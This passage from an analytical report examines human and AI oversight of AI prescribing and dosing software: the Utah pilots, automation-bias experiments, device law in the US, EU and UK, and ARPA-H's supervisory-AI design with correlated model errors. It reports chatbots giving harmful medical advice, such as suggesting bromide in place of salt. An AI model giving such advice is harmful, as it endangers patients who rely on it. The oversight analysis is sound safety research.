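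If the woman at home asks Doctronic to renew her losartan, the system will ask what else she takes. If she mentions the anti-inflammatory, the system may refer her to a doctor. If she forgets it, Surescripts is unlikely to show it, because she bought the drug without a prescription. The reviewing doctor would then see a routine request for a common blood pressure tablet.

The memorandum discussed requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or first arrange a free telehealth appointment, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to choose one of these and record the reason if they refuse. Its main argument was that ordinary renewals are often no better. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state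 have no primary care provider, so requiring either one could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

This is a fair point about the standard of comparison, but it weakens the state's defence of phase one. If a doctor's approval of an ordinary renewal is often a formality, a doctor's approval of an AI renewal may be one too. The memorandum also acknowledges that other settings have information the AI lacks. For instance, a pharmacist may know the customer and can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril (Drug Topics, 2026).

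The office proposed tightening the rules by removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and requiring current laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These rules address missing information, like the one suggested earlier for the woman at home. But the memorandum didn't propose the same test for furosemide or losartan, so the changes would not have helped her.

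### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic told KSL in July 2026 that it expected to fully automate renewals soon. In October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the program and dropped two drugs from the list.

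Utah has approved more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, started on 5 October and lets an AI system write first-time prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% once a month. Starting with acne creams is more cautious than starting with blood thinners, because kidney function matters far less for a drug that mostly stays on the skin.

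Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that a third company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, and that review of its renewals will also shift from before they are issued to afterward. The state has responded to some of the criticism. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will take part in the expanded program.

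### Experiments with wrong advice

The Utah results can't show how many errors the doctors missed, because nobody knows the right answer for every patient. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

The University of York's project on the safety of the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing policy, included a simulation in which 38 participants each saw six patients. Some of the AI's advice was unsafe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Doctors entered a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. They chose doses of two drugs, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change the doses.

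The doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but didn't go back to the chart or the monitor any more often. They probably recognised a bad dose because it was far from the one they had just chosen. This method works well if the doctor's own dose is about right.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable for catching errors. The doctors were treating a problem they knew well, had the patient in front of them, and had to commit to a dose before seeing the advice. A doctor clearing a queue of renewals sees the AI's answer first and may never make an independent judgment.

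Other experiments have found much more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got correct advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

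The doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. This happened even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

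In an earlier randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients were short of breath. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models diagnosed heart failure whenever a patient's body mass index was 30 or more. Biased models still lowered accuracy when clinicians were also given a picture showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

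Experienced clinicians catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups got about 80% of the scans right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced got 46%.

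Prescribing errors may be less common than these results suggest. In *Automation bias* (2014), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gave 26 British family doctors 20 prescribing cases with computer advice that was sometimes wrong. The doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases, and the advice improved their decisions in 13.1%. Doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often.

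These studies don't give a single catch rate, because their tasks and proportions of wrong advice differ. They do suggest that the 60% in the example is plausible. If a reviewer performed like the intensive care doctors, about two of the 30 errors would remain. About 16 would remain if the reviewer performed like the most experienced radiologists, and 24 if the reviewer performed like the least experienced.

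### Patients whom the clinician doesn't know well either

None of these experiments selected patients for unusual physiology. Jabbour and colleagues came closest, because some of their biased models failed for people of a particular age or weight, but such patients are common in hospitals.

The effect of experience is concerning because a doctor with 30 years in practice may never have chosen an antibiotic dose for a toddler on dialysis, which makes him a beginner in her case. Even the specialists in the study by Hambrick and colleagues had to consult the literature and each other to settle on her dose, so a single doctor with two minutes might have little basis for questioning a confident recommendation.

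If the reviewer catches only 20% of the 30 wrong answers about unfamiliar patients, 24 remain. When a patient's record lacks a variable that matters, the reviewer may catch almost none of the errors, because the reviewer and the system have the same record and will tend to make the same mistake.

A reviewer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The man with a clearance of 10 mL/min needs 100 mg of a drug whose average dose is 800 mg. A doctor who doesn't notice his clearance may think 100 mg is a typing error and increase the dose.

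In the example, the system is right about 70 of the 100 unfamiliar patients. If the reviewer wrongly changes 10% of those answers, she adds seven errors to the 12 she missed, for a total of 19. If she wrongly changes a little over a quarter of them, the total is back to 30, the same as without her review. The intensive care doctors rejected 29% of the safe recommendations, though many of the doses they preferred may have been just as safe.

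Review therefore helps unusual patients most when it adds new information. The reviewer might order a blood test, measure the drug's level after the first few doses, or call a specialist who sees such patients every week. Under referral, a service could do this more easily for 155 cases than for 10,000, but only for patients the system recognises as unusual.

### People who followed a chatbot's advice alone

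A few detailed medical reports describe people who came to harm after following a chatbot's advice with no clinician involved. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate, and spent about three weeks in hospital.

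The doctors didn't have his conversation with the chatbot, but when they asked a version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning. The man had no previous medical or psychiatric problems, and bromide would have poisoned almost anyone who ate it for months.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had double vision after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT's answer suggested that this could be a harmless after-effect, and he delayed going to hospital. The cause was a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. His recent procedure mattered to the diagnosis, but nothing about his physiology was rare.

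Neither case involved a patient whose physiology made ordinary advice dangerous. Two reports can't establish how often chatbots harm people, and harm to unusual patients would be especially easy to miss. If the woman at home reached hospital after taking too much of her medicine, her doctors would find failed kidneys and a combination of drugs known to injure them. They would have little reason to ask whether a chatbot had told her how many tablets to take.

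## What the law requires of human oversight

If a general chatbot told the woman at home how many tablets to take, probably no law required a clinician to check the answer first. Medical device law depends mostly on what a maker intends its software to do, so the same advice on dose could come from a closely regulated product or from one that no medical regulator has examined.

For each jurisdiction, three questions matter:

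- Must a clinician check the advice?
- Must the maker state which patients the system was built for?
- What happens when a patient falls outside that group?

Statutes and regulations are binding, whereas guidance only sets out how a regulator interprets the law or what an organisation recommends. A company that ignores a regulator's guidance still takes a risk.

### United States: when decision support is exempt

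In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which exempt software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as sensors.
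2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The requirement for independent review is the closest US device law comes to demanding human oversight. It covers whether the software is designed to make review possible, not whether a clinician carries it out. The software remains exempt even if a doctor approves every dose without reading the explanation.

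The FDA recommends that the maker name the intended patients and describe the data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether their patients are similar. The maker should also report any groups in which the software is untested or performs very unevenly. For each patient, the output should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Software that followed this advice would warn a doctor that a weight of 250 kg was unexpected, but it could still give a dose. It would not warn about the woman at home, because her last creatinine result was normal.

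Unlike the four criteria, these recommendations aren't binding, so a maker can enable independent review in some other way. Naming the intended patients isn't always enough to meet the independent-review criterion. One of FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its label clearly identifies the intended patients, but the program fails the criterion, partly because doctors can't see how the cases were distributed by site, ethnicity or breast density.

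Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it is a medical device, and its maker may need FDA's permission to sell it. For example, FDA allows Control-IQ+, the insulin pump software, to adjust doses without a clinician's approval, but only for stated ages and types of diabetes. Federal law still lets doctors prescribe a device for patients outside its permitted uses. The software can then advise those patients unless its own limits prevent it.

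FDA's examples show which software that advises on drugs or urgent decisions can be exempt. Software marked "no" is exempt only if a clinician can review the basis for its advice.

| Software | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Warns a clinician about low potassium when she prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | No |
| Judges the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk | Yes |
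| Uses daily blood chemistry to offer a clinician several options for intravenous fluid | No |
| Detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and alerts staff | Yes |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes to take before a meal | Yes |

The daily blood chemistry in the table includes creatinine, so exempt software could apparently detect that a patient's level had doubled since the previous day. But FDA treats repeated tests for heart damage over 24 hours as a pattern, which makes software that analyses them a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and continuous monitoring, so a developer who wanted to catch sudden kidney failure from tests every few hours couldn't be sure which rule applied.

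### The version in force

The FDA's current guidance is dated 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The law firm Covington says the January revision keeps most of the FDA's earlier policy, with two changes that affect dosing.

One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA interpreted the law as requiring a list of options, even when only one made sense. It has kept that interpretation but no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This could help the makers of dosing software, since a dose is often a single number. But Covington points out that FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". An ordinary patient may have one standard dose. The exception is hardest to justify for unusual patients like the toddler on dialysis,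 because specialists had to confer before agreeing on her dose.

The other change concerns software for time-critical decisions. Under the 2022 version, this software failed the criterion on supporting a professional, but it now fails the criterion on independent review because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The software is a device either way. According to an article in the National Law Review, the 6 January version still contained some of the old wording. The 29 January version deleted the remaining references to time-critical decisions.

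FDA gives automation bias as a reason for treating urgent decisions differently, since people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have little time. But a clinician can be short of time even when the decision isn't urgent, as when a doctor has a long queue of prescription renewals. FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training", but the guidance sets no minimum time for a review.

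### Software that advises patients directly

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. FDA's other policies on device software still apply, according to its page introducing the guidance, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the rules for software it considers low-risk. Drafts of the guidance from before 2022 would have extended this non-enforcement to some decision support for patients, but Covington found no such policy in the 2022 or 2026 versions.

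In principle, software faces stricter rules when patients use it without a clinician. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A poll in KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) found that 27% of American adults had used AI for questions about their physical health. Most of them presumably used products that the FDA hadn't reviewed for that purpose.

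This is possible because the definition of a device depends on intended use. A company can offer a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions and tell users not to rely on it for treatment. The FDA can disregard that disclaimer if the company's advertising or other conduct shows a medical purpose, but there is less evidence of such a purpose for a general chatbot than for an app with "dose" in its name.

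In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. It proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that independence ranges from providing information, such as a risk score, to taking fully autonomous actions, such as prescribing. A chatbot that tells a patient how many tablets to take would be somewhere in between, but it could do as much harm as software that prescribes.

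The FDA also suggests that tools for patients may need stronger controls, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). This is a good reason to treat the woman at home differently from a doctor who asks the same question. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice that her kidneys were failing and that the dose was wrong for failing kidneys.

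Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper doesn't settle the main question of which generative AI functions are devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's paper does make clear that a manufacturer must evaluate its finished device even if another company built the underlying language model, so a good safety record for the model alone would not be enough.

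FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. This would be risky for patients with unusual physiology. They are rare and harm to them is easy to miss, so it would be slow to show up in the data. Monitoring would protect them only if the maker recorded who they were and what happened to them.

### A device or the practice of medicine?

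US states license doctors and decide who may prescribe, while the FDA regulates devices, so software that prescribes on its own seems to fall under both state and FDA authority. Federal health officials have been trying to prevent a conflict over such systems, according to UA.News' *FDA and CMS seek to avoid regulatory gridlock over medical AI*, relaying a report by the health news outlet STAT.

The argument for FDA's authority is that software for treating disease is a device, regardless of who used to do the work. Congress exempted software that supports a professional, but the exemption doesn't cover a system that replaces one. States can argue that prescribing is part of medical practice, which Congress has traditionally left to them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's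 duties. The discussion paper may have added to the dispute by proposing to evaluate the competency of AI systems, which sounds a lot like what a licensing board does for doctors. FDA expressly declined to address whether it would need new legal powers.

The two claims are compatible, since a state could license an AI system to prescribe and FDA could still require its maker to prove it was safe. But permission from one doesn't replace permission from the other. Holland & Knight explain that Utah's pilots rely on a 2024 state law that lets officials suspend enforcement of particular state rules for a company testing AI. The state can't suspend federal law, which requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law. HealthDay reports that each prescription in the acne pilot carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Whether a name alone satisfies the federal requirement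 is debatable.

The agreements require human review as a condition of each pilot, not as a general rule of law. August AI, for example, needs written approval from regulators to reduce that review. Companies outside the pilots must still follow the ordinary rules on prescribing.

U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill numbered H.R. 238, would remove one of the federal obstacles by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The system would qualify only if state law authorised it to prescribe and FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill, lists the FDA routes that would count, including emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than ordinary approval.

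Neither condition requires a clinician to check each prescription or the AI to refuse patients unlike those in its training data. A state or the FDA could add such requirements, so the protection for such patients would depend on the state's and the FDA's terms.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. Its sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. It had no cosponsors in June 2026 (Legisletter's *H.R. 238*), and in August Modern Action still listed the referral as the latest action. It will lapse if the House and Senate don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

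States are regulating AI in medicine without waiting for Congress. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. Some states are also using existing law. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes as the first action of its kind by a state medical board. The firm thinks states will let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but will expect licensed people to remain accountable.

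Nobody has settled how accurate such systems must be. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's article whether 95%, 80% or 70% would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm. Even if a system met an agreed overall figure, it could still fail in small groups.

### European Union: two sets of rules

In the European Union, dosing software usually falls under both the medical device regulation and the AI Act. The device regulation generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment decisions before it is sold. If software that needs this assessment uses AI, it is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. Three articles of the Act are relevant to patients unlike those in the training data.

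Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on. The maker must also look for gaps in the data and consider how to address them. These requirements are stronger than FDA's recommendation to describe the data, because a maker can't comply just by admitting that its data are poor.

But representative data contain few unusual patients. The data behind GLUCOSE, for example, may accurately reflect who has heart surgery and still include too few people with end-stage kidney disease. A maker could also comply by narrowing the intended group to people with healthy kidneys, but that would be safe only if the system or its user could exclude everyone else.

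Article 13 requires instructions for "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use the system. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The device regulation also requires a maker to specify the target patients and any reasons not to use the device. A European maker therefore has to say whom the software is for, whereas FDA only advises makers of exempt US software to do so.

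Under Article 14, a person must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The design has to help that person understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The required measures depend on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The article doesn't require the overseer to be a clinician or to approve each dose, so an insulin pump could comply while adjusting doses every five minutes.

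The Act separately requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a hospital doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy among its staff.

### When the European duties begin

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. There are now two dates, as *Article 113* of the amended Act sets out:

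| High-risk system | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 10, 13 and 14 will therefore apply to a dosing system that is a medical device from 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this date was postponed from 2 August 2027. The device regulation already applies.

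Besides a delay, industry associations had asked for the requirements for AI in medical devices to come through the device rules alone. The European Parliament proposed moving the device rules to a part of the Act where few of its duties apply directly. Lawmakers did this for machinery but rejected it for medical devices, which remain subject to both the device rules and the Act.

One provision could still weaken the protection. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new duties apply to it, the maker can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A dosing device that first went on sale in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 10 for years. This rule spares makers from repeating approvals for products already in use, but it also allows training data with the same gaps to remain in use.

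The European Commission must also decide, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit duties under the Act because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties affected include those in Articles 10, 13 and 14. There is a reasonable case for limiting part of Article 13, since the device regulation already requires makers to identify the target patients. The case is weaker for Article 14, because the device regulation has no comparable article on human oversight.

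### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical software mainly through its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These binding regulations require a maker to supply the information a user needs to use a device safely, but they don't require a clinician to check each output. The UK regulator, the MHRA, gives dose calculation in its guidance as an example of a function likely to make software a device. So it matters, as in the United States, whether the maker intended the product to calculate doses.

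British law is stricter about prescribing. Only certain professionals, including doctors and some nurses and pharmacists, can prescribe a prescription-only medicine. An AI system can draft a prescription, but one of these professionals must issue it and take responsibility for it. These rules don't cover advice about tablets a patient already has at home.

The World Health Organization can only make recommendations. In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, it says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance on large general-purpose models goes further by calling for independent audits of widely used models, with results broken down by type of user, such as by age or disability. Such an audit might reveal that the advice was poor for a particular group, if the auditors included that group. Neither document sets specific rules for drug doses.

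### The woman at home and a general chatbot

Suppose the woman asks a general chatbot how much of her medicine to take. She already has the tablets, so the dispute over who may prescribe doesn't affect her. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, no clinician has to check the answer unless the chatbot counts as a medical device, and even then a regulator might allow it to answer without that check.

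If the chatbot isn't a device, its maker doesn't have to state which patients it suits. Device law also doesn't require the chatbot to ask about the patient's kidneys or refuse to answer. In the EU, the company must make sure she knows she is dealing with an AI system, but knowing this doesn't help her judge whether the dose is right.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would only partly help the patient, even if they applied. Article 13 is meant to inform deployers, and the Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. She would have to rely on the device regulation for instructions written for ordinary users.

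The law could still offer a remedy after she was harmed. In January 2026, companies settled five American lawsuits from families who alleged that chatbots had contributed to suicides and mental health crises among teenagers, according to Holland & Knight. The families argued, among other things, that the chatbots had no procedure for passing a user in danger to someone who could help. A similar argument might apply to a chatbot that gave her a dose without asking whether she was passing urine. But a settlement doesn't establish a legal rule, and she would have to show that the answer caused harm beyond the kidney failure she already had when she asked.

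If a company sold the same language model as an app for working out doses at home, the app would be very similar to the insulin calculator for patients that FDA gives as an example of a medical device. European law would probably treat it as a device too. Its maker would have to say who the app was for, and might exclude people with kidney failure. The woman could read that warning carefully and still use the app, because she doesn't know that her kidneys have failed.

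## Whether unchecked advice is better than no advice

A law could require a clinician to check every dose that software recommends before the patient gets it. The argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. Some patients will be unlike those in the training data.
2. Advice to these patients will be wrong more often than advice to others.
3. The system can't reliably tell who these patients are.
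4. A clinician would catch enough of the errors to justify the cost and delay.
5. Without unchecked advice, patients would get checked advice, not none.

If the first four claims are true, checked advice is better than unchecked advice. But a patient whose next appointment is four months away may not be able to choose checked advice, so the rule also depends on the fifth claim.

### Patients, errors and reviewers

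More data could weaken the first premise, since tens of millions of records will include most rare conditions. But they won't include every combination of those conditions, and more records won't supply a variable that nobody recorded. Few developers are likely to deny this premise.

The second premise has exceptions, such as the insulin pump software that helped pregnant women. Doctors also make more mistakes with unusual patients, so a system could do badly with them and still do better than their doctor. Diabetes in pregnancy shows how hard this is to judge. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, asked ChatGPT for insulin regimens for 60 pregnant patients, based on their details. Its first daily dose was on average 13.3 units higher than the clinicians' had been. That is a large gap, but no patient received ChatGPT's dose, so nobody knows which was better. The exceptions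 are a reason to test each group separately, but until someone has done so, the premise is the safer assumption.

Detectors often miss patients who are unusual in one dangerous way, which supports the third premise. However, a system may not need to recognise every unusual patient if a second AI, or a fixed rule such as requiring a recent kidney test, can stop the dangerous advice. The premise is strongest when no rule covers the danger and the second AI tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

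In experiments that bear on the fourth premise, reviewers missed 8% to 80% of wrong advice and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The premise is doubtful for a clinician who can only click "approve", but plausible for one who can phone the patient or order a blood test.

### The shortage of cardiologists

The fifth premise fails wherever nobody is available to check. This is the main reason for ADVOCATE, a program run by ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page says that preventable effects of cardiovascular disease cause more than 200,000 American deaths a year and that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The program is paying for an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, to look after people with heart failure between visits.

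Even people who have a doctor often don't get the treatment that works best. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, is one example. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies building the agent, explains that patients need four classes of drug, which a clinician introduces and increases over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three classes. Some patients can't tolerate the target doses, but that is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

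The map makes the shortage look more complete than it is. Counties without a cardiologist tend to be rural, so they contain much less than half of the population, and many of their residents can see a family doctor or travel. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the document that invited proposals, says that a clinician will "prescribe" the agent to each patient. The agent could let each clinician care for many more people, but someone without a clinician couldn't get it.

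ARPA-H announced in January 2026 that the agent would write and change prescriptions. TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* reports that the program manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants the agent to do essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone. The solicitation lets hospitals require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. In other situations, a second AI would decide whether the agent's proposal was safe to carry out or needed a clinician's review first.

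ARPA-H named the teams on 9 September 2026:

| Task | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for patients | Atman Health | A language model talks to the patient, and fixed rules make the clinical decisions |
| Agent for patients | Tempus AI | Adds continuous monitoring to its existing patient app |
| Agent for patients | Updoc | Rules written by clinicians check each action before the agent takes it |
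| Supervisory AI | Stanford University | Filters out unusual cases, applies rules, then audits the advice in depth |
| Trials in practice | Duke University | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Trials in practice | Kaiser Permanente | Use across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year, out of $62.7 million in total.

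Under the January timetable, the first tests use invented patients and start in month 9. A comparison with cardiologists starts in month 21, and the companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months. Randomised trials begin only after that and last 15 months. They compare the agent with usual care on hospital admissions, deaths from heart disease and other outcomes. The FDA would therefore receive the applications before anyone had results from the program's largest trials.

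The solicitation limits the agent's serious errors to less than 5% in the first phase and 3% in the second. EverGlade's *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* reports that a later amendment narrowed the work to heart failure and refined the evaluation criteria, so the final limits may differ. If the 3% applied to each decision about a medicine, a patient who needed ten such decisions would have about a 26% chance of at least one serious error. An agent could also meet the 3% limit while often making serious errors for a small group of patients. If it made them in 50% of decisions for 2% of patients, and in 2% of decisions for everyone else, its overall rate would be 2.96%.

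### Whether a second AI would make the same mistakes

The supervisory AI would watch both the patient's messages and the agent's advice. It would let an action proceed, send it to a clinician or put the agent into a safe mode. ARPA-H says it aims to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve each output. If ARPA-H succeeds, the supervisor will take over much of what the fourth premise assigns to a clinician.

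A supervisor can catch an AI agent's errors only if it tends to be right when the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them seriously wrong. If the supervisor has a 5% chance of missing each error, about 15 reach patients. Now suppose 60 of the 300 errors happened because the patient's record lacked a decisive fact, and the supervisor reads the same record. It misses all 60, plus about 5% of the other 240, so about 72 errors reach patients, almost five times as many.

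*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model judged others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

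These were mostly general exam questions, so the percentages don't carry over to doses, but they make it unwise to assume that two good models will fail independently. Agreement on a wrong answer is the most dangerous case for a supervisor. If the supervisor had chosen a different wrong dose, the disagreement could at least have sent the case to a clinician.

Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. Among four pairs answering difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. A developer could therefore choose a supervisor partly for how rarely it repeats the agent's mistakes, as long as the test includes the kind of patients the supervisor will encounter.

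ARPA-H is aware of the problem and requires developers to train the supervisor independently of the agent. But both will learn from the records of the same health systems. Both will also start from existing general models, because the program won't pay for a new one. If few patients in those records have a heart pump, for example, training the two separately won't make up for the lack of data.

Some parts of the design should help. The rules in Stanford's second stage don't come from patient records, so they can be right where both models are wrong. The solicitation also calls for the outside evaluator to test the agents' limits with unusual cases.

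The woman at home takes furosemide and losartan, which doctors often prescribe for heart failure. Suppose she has heart failure and uses such an agent. Her kidneys fail, she passes little urine, and her connected scale shows a gain of 3 kg from fluid. Worsening heart failure can cause the same weight gain, and the usual response is more furosemide. A supervisor given the same weight and the same three-week-old blood test as the agent may approve the increase. A rule requiring a new kidney test before any increase would stop both the agent and the supervisor from going ahead without one.

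### Trials against usual care

The closest trial to unsupervised dosing at home tested a smart speaker. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the speaker or to usual care for eight weeks. Patients in the speaker group reported their glucose and insulin every day, and the software told them how much insulin to take next. Their clinicians had chosen the starting dose, the target and the rules for changing the dose, but didn't approve each change.

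| Result after eight weeks | Speaker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average visits to a diabetes clinician | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mild episodes of low glucose | 11 | 10 |

This is good evidence against the fifth premise, at least for these patients. The people in usual care had clinicians, but their doses hardly changed between visits. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, although zero cases among 16 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

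The software in the trial followed published guidelines through fixed rules, and Nayak and colleagues explain that they didn't design it to decide doses independently, so the trial doesn't show that an AI chooses doses well. The trial does suggest a compromise on the rule about clinicians, who could approve the method in advance and leave the individual doses to the software.

A learned system has also done well against doctors. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to receive insulin doses set by an AI or by senior diabetes doctors. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the AI and 73.6% with the doctors. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI was not much worse. Doctors checked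 all 760 AI doses and changed eight. Those changes might still have prevented the most serious harm, and the patients had hospital staff around them.

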